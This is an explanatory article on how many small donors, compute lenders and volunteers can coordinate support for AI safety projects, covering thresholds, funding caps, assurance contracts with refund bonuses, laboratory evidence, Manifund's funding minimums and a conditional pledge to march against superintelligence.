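# How Many Small Contributors Can Coordinate Their Money, Computing Power and Time for AI Safety

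## Why do many small contributions end up in the wrong places?

Donor coordination is the problem of spreading many separate gifts over several projects so that each gets enough to work with and none gets more than it can use. Economists study it mainly in charity and crowdfunding, where strangers give to the same causes without knowing one another's plans. It also arises in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its supporters give money to research groups and campaigns, lend computing power to experiments, or test AI models without pay. Most of them give too little for any single gift to decide whether a project goes ahead. What a gift achieves therefore depends on what a few hundred other people do, which the giver usually can't find out.

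### Six hundred supporters and three projects

Suppose 600 supporters have $100 each and three projects need exactly $20,000 each. The $60,000 is enough for all three. Half of the supporters choose project A, the best known, while 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A receives $30,000, B $18,000 and C $12,000, so only A starts. Unless B and C return their money, $40,000 of the $60,000 buys nothing, because A has $10,000 more than it needs and B and C can't start. If 100 of A's 300 supporters had given elsewhere, 20 to B and 80 to C, all three projects would have started.

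A project's threshold is the smallest total it needs before any contribution to it does any good. A conference, for example, can't take place until there is enough money to rent the hall. A project's cap is the total above which it can use little more, or the most that a rule or law lets it accept. In the example, both are $20,000, which simplifies the arithmetic but is unusual. Most real projects have a gap between their threshold and their cap, and returns diminish within it. The first researcher matters more than the fifth, and the fifth matters more than a better office. A gift in that range still helps, though often less than it would have helped a project just short of its threshold.

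Crowdfunding records show the same pattern. *Redistributing Funds across Charitable Crowdfunding Campaigns* (Brucato, Abouzied and Blauvelt, 2017) examines 228 finished campaigns from LaunchGood, a site that serves mainly Muslim donors, and computes how many could have met their goals if the same donations had been distributed differently. In reality, 85 campaigns (37%) met their goals. If money could have moved freely between campaigns that overlapped in time, without making any successful campaign fail, 180 (79%) could have met them. Free movement ignores what donors wanted, however. If each donor's money could have moved only among campaigns that donor had backed, the number would have been 109 (48%).

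They also tried leaving the successful campaigns with every dollar and moving only the donations made to failed ones. That alone would have rescued 90 campaigns, compared with 95 when the winners' surplus could move too, so the money scattered over failures mattered far more than the surplus. In the three-project example, it would rescue only B, because B and C have $30,000 between them. These retrospective calculations assume that people would have given as much to a site that might move their money. Brucato and colleagues doubt that they would if the money could go to campaigns they dislike.

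### What a project can absorb

Contributors have limited money, time and hardware, and recipients can use only so much of what they are given, because someone has to process the gifts, answer the volunteers and check their work. If a hundred volunteers each write ten test questions, someone has to read a thousand questions.

In 2013 GiveWell, a US organisation that researches charities and recommends a few of them, paused its recommendation of its top choice, the Against Malaria Foundation, because the foundation had more money than it could quickly use. GiveWell's *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)* (2013) reports that donors who followed GiveWell's advice had given the foundation $10.6 million since late 2011, most of which it had not yet managed to commit. Its earlier projects had each distributed a few hundred thousand mosquito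 nets through nonprofit partners. It now had enough money for about 4 million nets, which meant negotiating with governments that had larger funders to choose from and, GiveWell suspected, were reluctant to meet the foundation's reporting demands.

More money might have helped. GiveWell thought that $30–40 million could have eased the talks, because the foundation could then have supplied a whole country alone. The foundation had outgrown one way of working but was not yet big enough for the next. It also disputed that it had hit a cap, saying it could give out every net it could buy if it accepted high rates of theft. A cap therefore depends partly on the recipient's own standards.

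Caps also change, and outsiders estimate them badly. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $1 billion to GiveWell. Under *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), a GiveWell employee recalled that many people had estimated that it could grant at most $500–600 million that year, and that its plans roughly doubled once it expected more money. But another commenter pointed out that GiveWell had granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Even if GiveWell grants all the money, returns diminish. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that GiveWell has lowered the bar for its grants this year from eight times its cost-effectiveness benchmark to six, so the weakest grant it will accept does about a quarter less good per dollar. The post, whose author runs a fund that competes for the same donors, still advises people who give thousands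 to keep giving to GiveWell and people who give millions to look elsewhere.

A recipient that is warned in advance can increase the amount of money it can use before the money arrives. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent part of 2026 building a supply chain for handsets. It hopes for gifts from the newly rich staff of AI companies and does not want a shortage of $15 phones to delay distributing the money.

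In AI safety, the shortage is often one step earlier, among the people who decide on grants. Coefficient Giving spends at least ten times as much as almost every other funder in the field, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), yet it closed an open call for proposals because it wanted its staff for other work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for job applicants written from inside the organisation, Muehlhauser (2026) says that each unfilled post usually leaves millions of dollars idle for another year. One reader questioned this and named five organisations that could each use $10 million more. Muehlhauser replied that a good group may still have a funding gap for several reasons. For example, it may want other funders, be waiting for review, or have just won a large grant that outsiders don't know about.

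### How the gifts go astray

That last possibility, that nobody sees the totals, is the simplest cause of misplaced gifts. In *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), Matt Brooks and a small team announce a public database of AI safety projects and complain that outsiders cannot tell a fully funded project from one that needs $30,000 to last another quarter. With a running total, A's 201st supporter in the example would have known that A had enough. The first 200 would have learned very little from it, since a total helps only those who give after others.

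Good advice can also misdirect money if everyone follows it. Suppose all 600 supporters read a list with A at the top and give to A. A collects $60,000, one project starts as before, and the surplus grows from $10,000 to $40,000. This is what happened with the mosquito nets. None of the 600 supporters chose foolishly, and if they had only $20,000 among them, sending all of it to A would have been ideal. But a ranking of the best projects doesn't show readers how many others have already acted on it.

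A large funder can also redirect small contributions. Suppose one promises to make up whatever B and C lack. All three projects now start, and the funder pays $10,000. If one of A's supporters switches $100 to B, B still ends up with $20,000, and the funder has $100 more to spend elsewhere. This is displacement, which philanthropists also call "funging": one donor's gift causes another donor to give less to the same project and more elsewhere. The small contributor has in effect given the $100 to the funder. In notes of a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali, Open Philanthropy (2016), now called Coefficient Giving, recorded that people are then likely to lose their reason to give to such charities.

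A funder can avoid this by "splitting", which means committing in advance to a fixed share of the gap, so that a small donor's extra dollar raises the project's total by a dollar. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that any gap left this year carries over into the next, so a dollar given now reduces next year's gap and the funder's share of it.

Donors have a motive to wait if they expect their gifts to replace money that others would have given. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014), Alice and Bob are each willing to fill the same charity's funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan first can leave the charity to the other and fund something else, so both keep quiet and hold back. *Philanthropic coordination*, an online encyclopedia entry, points out that if each donor leaves their shared favourite charity to the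 other, it gets nothing. GiveWell thinks they should tell each other the truth and each pay half.

GiveWell thought that SCI, a deworming charity, could use $6.3 million, while a donor who planned to give it $1 million put the figure at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the donor's million towards its own target, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million and the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had said nothing until the end of the season, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, so that half of the gift added to what SCI received and the donor had some reason to be open next time. GiveWell also refused to post frequent updates on what each charity had raised, because they would inform donors but also reward whoever gave last. It promised a notice only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum.

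### The more options, the fewer successes

Even without reputations, recommendations or a large funder, people still face the difficulty of picking the same project. *Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in Bologna that measured this difficulty with 240 people, mostly undergraduates. They played in groups of four that stayed together for 12 rounds, and each member received 55 tokens per round. A token kept was worth two points. If the group put at least 132 tokens into a collective account, each of the four members received one point for every token in it, plus a bonus of 30 points. If the group put in fewer than 132, those tokens were lost.

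A member who kept every token was guaranteed 110 points. If all four members contributed 33 tokens, each earned 206, but a member who contributed 33 while the others contributed nothing finished with 44. Twelve groups had one collective account, and another 12 had four accounts but only enough tokens to fill one.

| Accounts on offer | Average tokens given, of 55 | Success in round 1 | Success over all rounds |
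|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37.4 | 75% | 81% |
| Four identical | 28.3 | 0% | 48% |
| Four, one with a higher bonus | 36.2 | 75% | 81% |
| Four identical, one highlighted at random | 30.2 | 58% | 63% |
| Four, one with a lower bonus | 27.2 | 0% | 38% |

With four identical accounts, no group succeeded in the first round, and members earned 58 points on average, about half what they would have had by doing nothing. People responded by spreading their tokens or giving none. The groups learned, and from the fifth round on they succeeded more than half the time. But each member had the same three partners throughout and a full report after every round, which donors to real projects seldom have.

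The difficulty disappeared when one account was clearly better than the others. Highlighting one account at random seems to have helped a little, though with 12 groups per version, the overall difference from four unmarked accounts could be chance. Making an account stand out helps a group coordinate only if members also want to fund it. In the last row, one account paid a bonus of 30 while the other three paid 40. A group that settled on the account paying 30 would probably have done well, but members tried for the higher bonus, could not agree on which of the three to fill, and earned less than groups with a single account.

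A later experiment by Corazzini and colleagues is closest to the three-project example. Each member got 220 tokens, and a group could fill all four accounts with 60% of its tokens. Groups filled at least one account in 77% of rounds but all four in only 24%. These results reflect both selfishness and confusion, because members earned two points for each token they kept and only one for each token they put in a successful account.

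How far this applies to charity depends on the threshold. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd found in 2010 that a longer list of charities did not put people off giving one euro, but one euro does not determine whether a large charity succeeds. Contributions to failed projects were also lost in the game, whereas most crowdfunding sites refund them. The Bologna team expected refunds to make people more persistent without removing the effect, but this experiment did not test that. *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, by Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, describes a further experiment in which group members had unequal means and different favourites. Groups tended to coordinate, but on the option that the wealthiest member preferred.

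### What a remedy can change

The remedies people have tried address different parts of the loss. Some protect contributors from shortfalls. An assurance contract collects contributions only if they reach the threshold. A conditional pledge works the same way for actions, with each person promising to act only if a stated number of others promise too. With an assurance contract, the supporters of B and C keep their $30,000, but A is still the only one to start.

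Other mechanisms limit surplus. A project can stop accepting gifts at its cap, or it can keep a list of people who have agreed in advance to help and ask only as many as it needs (a pledge-then-call registry). A's last 100 supporters then still have their $100 each, but neither mechanism directs 20 of them to B and 80 to C.

That takes a better choice of project, which shared lists, pooled funds and donor lotteries are meant to provide. In a pooled fund, donors leave the decision to appointed grantmakers. In a donor lottery, a draw weighted by the size of each gift picks one donor to direct the whole pool. Whoever directs all $60,000 can make three grants of $20,000. They can also decide that C is not worth funding, even though it has 120 supporters.

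## How does an assurance contract work, and when does it fail?

Kickstarter, a site where people raise money for films, games and other creative projects, runs on assurance contracts. It collects pledges only if a campaign reaches its goal by the deadline, and no campaign can last longer than 60 days. A contract like this protects the supporters of B and C in the three-project example. It is harder to tell whether it makes B and C more likely to start, a question economists have worked on since the 1980s.

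### Why a refund is not enough

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyses the contract with a streetlight. Suppose the light costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two neighbours. Each offers a contribution. If the offers total at least $100, a collector buys the light, and otherwise the collector returns the money. Suppose both offer $50. Neither gains by changing their offer while the other's stays the same, because a lower offer loses the light and a higher one wastes money. Economists call this an equilibrium. Any other split of the $100 in which neither pays more than $60, such as $45 and $55, is also an equilibrium.

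Two offers of nothing are also an equilibrium. A neighbour who expects the other to offer nothing would have to pay the full $100 to get a light worth $60 to them, so they offer nothing too. If each expects the other to offer nothing, both expectations therefore prove correct. The refund means that a neighbour loses no money if the project fails, but one who expects it to fail still has no reason to offer any.

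Bagnoli and Lipman argue that careful neighbours would avoid this. Nobody has a reason to offer more than $60. If each knows that about the other, each can see that an offer below $40 will never buy the light, while a slightly higher one might, and is refunded if it doesn't. Once both offer more than $40, each would gain by making up whatever is missing. They prove that this kind of reasoning leaves only outcomes in which the light is fully funded, however many neighbours there are, provided the light is worth more to them together than it costs. But the proof depends on everyone knowing what the light is worth to everyone else, which they call a very strong assumption, and it doesn't hold for six hundred strangers.

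The contract is also harder to design when a project can come in several sizes. Suppose each of two neighbours values a first light at $100 and a second at $70, and that one light costs $100 and two cost $230. The second light is worth buying, since it adds $140 of benefit for $130. But if the collector takes contributions once and buys as many lights as the money allows, at least one neighbour must give $115 or more to fund both. That neighbour could give $100 less and lose only the second light, worth $70 to them. Bagnoli and Lipman propose collecting for one light at a time, with a new target in each round. An AI safety group could do the same by raising money for its first researcher and then opening a separate contract for the second.

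### Paying contributors when a project fails

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons for not contributing. In his example, a river will flood a plain unless the residents build a dike six feet high. A resident who stays home because the others will finish the dike is free-riding. A resident may also stay home because nobody else will come, and this would happen even in a town where everyone refused to free-ride, if they didn't know that about one another. Many small donors to AI safety are probably in this second position, willing to pay their share but afraid of wasting it.

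A plain assurance contract should reassure contributors, but Tabarrok points out that it can still fail if accepting takes any small effort or expense, such as a walk to the town hall. People who expect the contract to fail then don't accept, and so it fails. He proposes adding a refund bonus, an extra payment to everyone who accepted if the contract fails. He calls this a dominant assurance contract because accepting can become a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.

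Take ten people who each value a project at $15. An organiser asks each for $10 and promises $1 to everyone who accepted if the contract fails. The project goes ahead only if all ten accept. Each person then faces these results:

| | All nine others accept | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $15 − $10 = $5 | $1 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Accepting is better in both columns, so optimists and pessimists both accept. Under a plain assurance contract the $1 would be $0, and a pessimist would expect the same result from accepting or declining. The bonus can be small because it only has to break that tie. If everyone understands the table, everyone accepts and the organiser never pays the bonus.

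Now suppose that seven acceptances are enough:

| | Five or fewer others accept | Exactly six others accept | Seven or more others accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $15 |

In the last column, refusing is better because the project goes ahead anyway, so accepting is no longer dominant. In every equilibrium where each person makes a definite choice, exactly seven accept and three get the project free. If any of the seven pulled out, the project would fail, and an eighth would pay $10 for nothing. But there are 120 ways to choose seven people out of ten, and the contract doesn't specify which seven should accept. If the ten can't talk and each accepts with the same probability, they are indifferent between accepting and refusing when that probability is about 57%. Seven or more then accept only about 30% of the time. Without the bonus, the probability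 of each person accepting is 48%, and the project goes ahead 14% of the time.

The seven-of-ten case is the usual one for charitable projects, because no organiser can insist that every possible supporter join. Even an eighth supporter who cares only about the cause would rather send the $10 to a project that still needs it, so they too have to guess what the others will do.

Tabarrok also drops the assumption that everyone values the project equally. If the project costs almost nothing and people's private valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a profit-maximising organiser requires about half of a large group to accept, and the contract succeeds about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes from a similar analysis that these contracts can't raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who can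 be relied on to value a project above some minimum.

A fixed $1 bonus suits a fixed price, but donors give different amounts. In 2014 the economist Robertas Zubrickas proposed a bonus proportional to each pledge. Suppose the same ten people can pledge whatever they like towards $100, with a 20% bonus if the total falls short, and pledges have stuck at $60. Anyone who pledges another dollar gets 20 cents more if the project fails, so everyone has a reason to pledge more. Near the target, someone who has pledged $10 gets $2 if the project fails and $5 of net benefit if it succeeds, so they want it to succeed. With a 60% bonus, failure would pay them $6, and the group would do better by stopping just short. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) gives the general condition that the bonuses together must not exceed the project's net value. Here that value is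 $150 − $100 = $50, so a 20% bonus, which totals at most $20, is safe, but a 60% bonus, which could total nearly $60, isn't.

### What happened in the laboratory

The most informative test is *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021). Groups of ten Purdue University students had two minutes to fund projects, with two projects always open at once. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars, worth six real dollars, and gave each member a benefit of between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, known only to that member. Members could pledge repeatedly but not withdraw, and everyone saw the running total. If a project missed its target, its contributors received a refund alone, a refund plus a 20% bonus on all pledges, or a refund plus a 20% bonus on pledges made in the first minute, depending on the project.

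| Rule | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects | Average pledged after one minute | Average bonus cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 | 164 | none |
| 20% bonus on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 165 | 21 |
| 20% bonus on first-minute pledges | 67.0% | 50 | 234 | 13 |

Every project was worth funding, since even the least valuable was worth 469 to its group. When members were promised only a refund if a project failed, more than half the projects still failed, and most of those were not close to being funded. The failures began early, as members who saw few pledges in the first minute were less likely to pledge in the second, much as Tabarrok's pessimists stay away from the town hall.

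A bonus on all pledges removed most of that pessimism but encouraged people to wait. Cason and colleagues recorded when a project first got close enough to its target for one member to gain by completing it alone. With a bonus on all pledges, the median project reached that point after 110 of the 120 seconds, which left too little time to settle who would pay. With a bonus on early pledges only, the median was 58 seconds. The difference in success between the two bonus rules could be due to chance, but the early bonus clearly cost less. The size of the bonus also mattered, as a 10% bonus on early pledges raised success only to 49%.

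With two projects to choose from, members were much more likely to make their first pledge to a project with an early bonus than to one with only a refund. A bonus on one project could in principle draw supporters away from the other, but the kind of bonus on the rival project had little measurable effect on a project's chance of success. Most of the groups that played with a bonus on all pledges came from an earlier experiment, published by Cason and Zubrickas in 2019, which varied how many projects were open at once.

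Without bonuses, a refund may make it harder for donors to coordinate when there are several projects to choose from. In 2014 Rick Wash and Jacob Solomon simulated a crowdfunding site in the laboratory and compared a rule that returned money from failed projects with one that let the projects keep it. The refund drew somewhat more money in total, but people who could get their money back spread it over more projects, and a smaller share of the projects succeeded. Donors who stood to lose their gifts concentrated on projects that others were likely to back. This gives reason to doubt that refunds would have helped the Bologna groups with four identical accounts.

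Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, tested refunds in a game where contributions produced some benefit even below the threshold, and reaching the threshold added more. Almost every group reached it, and automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly. Refunds presumably matter most when a partly funded project achieves nothing.

The newest experiment, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), is closest to the seven-of-ten case. It tested land sales in which several owners had to agree before any sale went through, and an owner who held out while enough others sold could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised the number of sales by 35%, and owners met the threshold nearly twice as often.

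Tabarrok writes in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses work in laboratory tests. The results support him, though he invented the mechanism and he, Cason and Zubrickas ran most of the tests. Their subjects were mainly students who knew exactly what each project was worth to them. A donor to an AI policy group doesn't know what the group's work is worth to them, and may get almost no personal benefit from it.

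### What a cap and a second round add

In the three-project example, a threshold alone leaves A with its surplus and doesn't bring the supporters of B and C together. Trying again gives the same result unless people change their choices.

Suppose each project also has a cap of $20,000 and there is a second round. A closes after its 200th supporter, so 100 people still have their $100. If B and C keep their pledges open instead of refunding them at the first deadline, B needs 20 more supporters and C needs 80. Even if all 100 people prefer B, it closes after 20 of them pledge, and the other 80 can choose C or keep their money. If all 80 choose C, all three projects start. If B and C had refunded everyone first, 400 people would have had to pledge in the second round instead of 100.

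Some crowdfunding platforms, such as ConnectionPoint, already let organisers cap a campaign at its goal. The second round is harder because supporters must come back and agree to fund a project they didn't choose at first. The example has no spare money, so a single refusal would leave B or C $100 short. A platform could ask donors in advance to name a second choice and move their money automatically. Brucato and colleagues think a donor who backs three campaigns at once and wants them all to succeed might let her money be moved among them. They also warn that organisers who expect a share of other campaigns' surplus may put less effort into their own.

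A project that has raised too much can also return part of the money, which economists call a rebate. If A accepted all $30,000 and returned the surplus in proportion, each of its 300 supporters would get $33.33. That is fairer than turning away whoever came last, but it is worse for B and C, which would then have to persuade 300 people who each have only a third of their original gift to give again. In theory, a rebate does not harm the contract itself, because Bagnoli and Lipman show that their result holds under any rule where contributing an extra dollar never raises the contributor's rebate by more than a dollar.

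In a 1998 laboratory experiment, Melanie Marks and Rachel Croson compared three rules for surplus, the contributions above the funding target: discarding it, returning it in proportion to contributions, and spending it on more of the same good. Groups contributed most when the surplus bought more of the good. That helps a single project, but when several projects compete for the same donors, the rule that attracts the most money also lets one project keep growing while the others wait.

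### Who pays the bonus, and for which projects?

In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur offers the bonus and expects to profit from the project. A nonprofit has no profit to cover the bonuses. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk, reports that about a third of contracts pay out, although in theory none should. On a $20,000 target, a 20% bonus costs the organiser just under $4,000 if the campaign narrowly fails.

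One solution is to include the cost of the bonuses in the target. Cason and colleagues calculated what their organisers would have earned if each project had cost 273 and the rest of the 300 target had been markup. The average gain per project was 15.4 with only a refund, 16.4 with an early bonus and 3.1 with a bonus on all pledges, so the early bonus roughly paid for itself. With the same markup, a group that needs $20,000 would have to ask for about $22,000 and keep the difference to cover bonuses if its next campaign fails. Alternatively, a large donor could promise the bonuses. In the three-project example, covering the gaps at B and C would cost that donor $10,000, while guaranteeing a 20% bonus at both would cost less than $8,000 at worst and nothing if both succeeded.

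A bonus could also attract money to weak projects, though Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that it mostly does the opposite, because an organiser with a poor project is more likely to fail and have to pay the bonus. They tested this with 168 students taking turns as inventors and investors. An invention needed $1 from each of two investors. A good one returned $3 to each, a bad one lost their money, and an investor who stayed out always got $1.50. Inventors knew whether their invention was good, but investors knew only if they received a warning, which happened a quarter of the time for bad inventions. In one version, inventors chose whether to promise a $1 bonus to anyone who invested alone. In the other, a random draw decided.

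When inventors could choose whether to offer the bonus, they offered it on 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones. Good projects were funded 45.9% of the time when inventors had this choice, against 17.5% when bonuses were random. Bad projects were funded about as often either way, at 12.7% and 13.5%. But bad projects whose inventors risked offering a bonus were funded 31% of the time, and the rest only 4%. The bonus was a useful signal of quality, but some inventors used it to get bad projects funded.

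The signal has another weakness for charity, because a project that is sure to reach its target can offer a bonus cheaply even if its work is poor. A popular project can therefore promise one more easily than an obscure project that would do more good.

Some people might pledge only to collect the bonus. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, an online post about refund bonuses, expects such people to be upset if the project succeeds and they have to pay, and thinks some might try to sabotage it. In the ten-person example, someone who values the project at only $4 gains $1 if the contract fails and loses $6 if it succeeds, so they can expect to profit from pledging only if the chance of success is below one in seven. Bonus hunters will therefore avoid contracts that look likely to succeed, but those who join a doubtful one have a reason to want it to fail.

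### Waiting, and setting the target

Money pledged to a contract is not available for anything else until the deadline. If B's supporters had pledged on the first day of a 60-day campaign that failed, their $18,000 would have sat unused for two months. This is less of a problem on sites like Kickstarter, which charge donors only after a campaign succeeds, because donors keep the cash in the meantime. Manifund, a US charity that hosts public grant proposals, many of them for AI safety, has required donors to deposit money before they can pledge it. A refund bonus compensates donors for the wait, rather like interest paid only on failed contracts.

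Shorter deadlines help too, but they give organisers less time to find supporters. Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?* describes the pressure to reach the goal as an advantage because it gives early backers a reason to recruit others.

The funding target is often the weakest part of the contract. Tabarrok limits his argument to projects that come in one natural size, such as a bridge or a lighthouse, or whose best size an organiser can work out. Most AI safety projects fit neither description. A research group could do something useful with $30,000 and more with $80,000, so its organiser has to choose a target. If the target is too high, the contract returns money that would have done some good. If it is too low, donors pay for a project that is too small to work, which the contract was supposed to prevent.

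Some platforms let a campaign succeed before it reaches its full goal. *What happens if the campaign I pledged to does not succeed?* explains that campaigns on the film site Seed&Spark succeed once they reach 80% of their goal. An organiser who needs $20,000 should therefore ask for $25,000.

### Minimum funding on Manifund

On Manifund, a founder sets a funding goal, a lower minimum and a deadline. Manifund pays out only if donors together offer at least the minimum by the deadline, the founder signs a grant agreement, and Manifund gives its approval. Otherwise the donors' money goes back to their accounts. In effect, the minimum is the threshold and the goal roughly indicates the cap.

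A founder who sets the minimum below the funding goal can describe a smaller version of the project. In one proposal on Manifund, the full budget of $52,750 would pay for a study testing messages about AI risk on the public, and the $25,000 minimum would pay for only the core experiments. In a Manifund funding round that ended in early 2024, founders had to use one figure for both the minimum and the goal. Manifund reported that this forced them to choose between a better chance of raising anything and a chance of raising more.

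A very low minimum offers donors little protection. In *Civitech Incubator*, Quirk sought up to $1 million for a programme to train founders of civic projects and set the minimum at $10,000, or 1% of the goal. A single offer from one of Manifund's founders was enough to meet it. The programme had already raised money for its overheads, so $10,000 may have been of some use, but the programme put the cost of each participant at $50,000.

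Manifund has funded 520 projects with a total of $18 million. These totals are weak evidence of how well minimums coordinate small donors, partly because they count only successes and partly because much of the money came from large donors. Manifund sent $2.06 million to projects in 2023 and attributed $135,000 of it to donors and investors independently spending their own money. Its open call that year drew 150 proposals and raised $95,000 from about 40 people, an average of about $630 per proposal.

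The clearest outcome data come from a 2024 round linked to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Projects that its author, Scott Alexander, had not chosen to fund directly could offer investors a share of any prize they later won. Investors' offers went through only if together they covered a project's minimum by the closing date. Twelve projects reached their minimum and raised about $50,000 in total. To draw in more people, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. Most projects needed more than $500, so the volunteers had to agree on which ones to back. A shared chat channel worked well for the few who used it, but Manifund judged that the rest coordinated far less well than they could have. The minimum protected volunteers from putting their $500 into a project that raised too little, but it didn't show them which projects the others were backing.

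Manifund's review of 2023 listed dominant assurance contracts among the mechanisms it might try. Its instructions to founders mention a minimum and a deadline but no bonus. Surplus money has sometimes gone back to donors for other reasons, as when a sleep-research project found a large outside funder and announced on its page, *Ozempic for sleep*, that it was only fair to return everyone's personal donations.

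## Can a conditional pledge fill a protest march?

One conditional pledge in AI safety asks people to march in Washington for an international treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than any human. The pledge grew out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. The organisers believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Many AI researchers disagree.

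### The terms and the count

People who sign the pledge on the book's website, under *March to Stop Superintelligence*, leave an email address and promise to march if 100,000 people make the same promise. The organisers would then set a date and aim to give at least a month's notice, or less if an emergency had led people to sign. Signers pay no deposit, earn no bonus and face no penalty for staying home, and the pledge has no deadline. The organisers say that reaching 100,000 might take months or years, and that they will turn to other strategies if it doesn't happen. They set the condition because they think a large march can be powerful but a small one can send the wrong message.

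Few marches get that big. In January 2025 a coalition of progressive groups held the People's March in Washington two days before the presidential inauguration. Brookings' *What we learned from the People's March about attitudes toward political violence* (2025) puts the crowd at 100,000 or more, but the organisers' figure, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), was just over 50,000. The AI march would have to match or double a protest that had established national organisations behind it.

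The list had 711 names around February 2026, when the page's designer promoted it in the forum post *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*. The designer hoped to pass 1,000, seeing it as the smallest number at which visitors might start to believe in the march and the list might start to snowball. By 31 May it had 1,056 pledges, and 1,896 people had asked to be notified about marches. The list had gained 345 names in about four months, and at that rate it would need another 95 years to reach its target. The heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, so the list may have grown faster since then.

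### Who has to go first

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why two similar crowds can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person at 0 starts protesting alone, which is enough for the person at 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person at 2. Eventually all 100 are protesting.

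If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person at 0 still starts, but nobody is willing to be second, and the protest ends with one participant. An observer would conclude that this crowd cared much less about the cause than the first, although 99 of its 100 members are the same.

A conditional pledge can fix this because nobody has to go first. Suppose the organiser of the second crowd asks people to protest if three sign up. The person at 0 and the two people at 2 can all sign, since none needs more than two others. Their protest of three brings in the person at 3, then the person at 4, and so on until all 100 have joined. A pledge for 100 would also work, because nobody needs more than 99 others, but a pledge for three is far easier to fill.

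In other crowds a small pledge achieves nothing. Suppose ten people will protest whatever happens and the other 90 will come only if at least 80 others do. A pledge that takes effect at ten signatures produces a protest of ten, which attracts nobody else. A pledge that needs 50 signatures never gets them, because the 90 won't commit to a protest that might be that small. They will sign only if the pledge requires at least 81 signatures.

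Both examples assume that people sign as soon as the terms suit them. But the designer hopes signatures will snowball, which implies that many people look at the count before deciding whether signing is worth the trouble. In that case the pledge still needs a cascade, on a web page instead of in the street, and someone still has to be among the first thousand to sign. Signing takes about 30 seconds, but as with a plain assurance contract, even a small effort can put off people who expect the pledge to fail.

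### One large march or several smaller ones

Commenters on the designer's post disagreed about the number, and much of their disagreement depends on which of these two crowds they had in mind. One proposed starting with 10,000 people in San Francisco, arguing that the march would reach the news and show others that joining was normal, so the next might draw 15,000 and the one after that 20,000. The commenter cited Moscow in 2011, where a first rally of 50,000 to 100,000 people against electoral fraud led to a second about twice as large. The designer replied that a movement that starts with 50,000 people is not comparable to one that starts with 10,000.

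Another commenter would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000, and wondered how much the number on the page had influenced that feeling. The 90 people in the second example are like this commenter, and no series of small marches would get them to attend.

The designer first said that marches of 10,000 would achieve almost nothing, then withdrew the remark and argued instead that they take nearly as much work as marches of 100,000. Even the smaller march would require recruiting strangers and asking famous people for favours, which are hard to ask for twice. Supporters also tire of repeated requests, and a long series of protests might turn into a general campaign against technology, which politicians would find easier to dismiss. A conditional pledge lets the organisers find out whether a large march is possible before they commit much to it.

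The claim that small marches backfire got less support. One commenter pointed out that Greta Thunberg began the school climate strikes alone, and that a failed protest usually sends no message because hardly anyone hears about it.

Others suggested a separate threshold for each city, perhaps with a further threshold for the number of cities. People are much more likely to attend a march near home than to cross the country for one. On 28 March 2026, researchers surveyed the crowd at a Washington rally that was part of No Kings 3, a national day of protest. American University's *Environmental Equity, Conflict, & Justice* reports that about 85% of respondents lived in the District of Columbia. There were rallies elsewhere that day, so the survey doesn't show how many people would travel if there were only one. The designer thinks no city has more than a few thousand likely marchers, so most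 of the 100,000 would have to travel anyway, and they might as well go where the politicians are.

### Do people join because others do?

In Granovetter's model, a larger expected crowd can only make a person more willing to come. Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang tested this in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), with students at a Hong Kong university before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. They asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group how many students were planning to attend, and afterwards they asked all the students whether they had gone. Students who learned that more people were going than they had thought became less likely to go, while those who learned that fewer were going became more likely to. Many apparently left the march to others, like the free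 riders in Tabarrok's dike example.

*Free-riding in climate protests* (2023), by Johannes Jarke-Neuert, Grischa Perino and Henrike Schwickert, found the same among about 1,500 adults in Germany's four largest cities. When the expected share of participants rose by one percentage point, a person's chance of attending fell by about two thirds of a percentage point.

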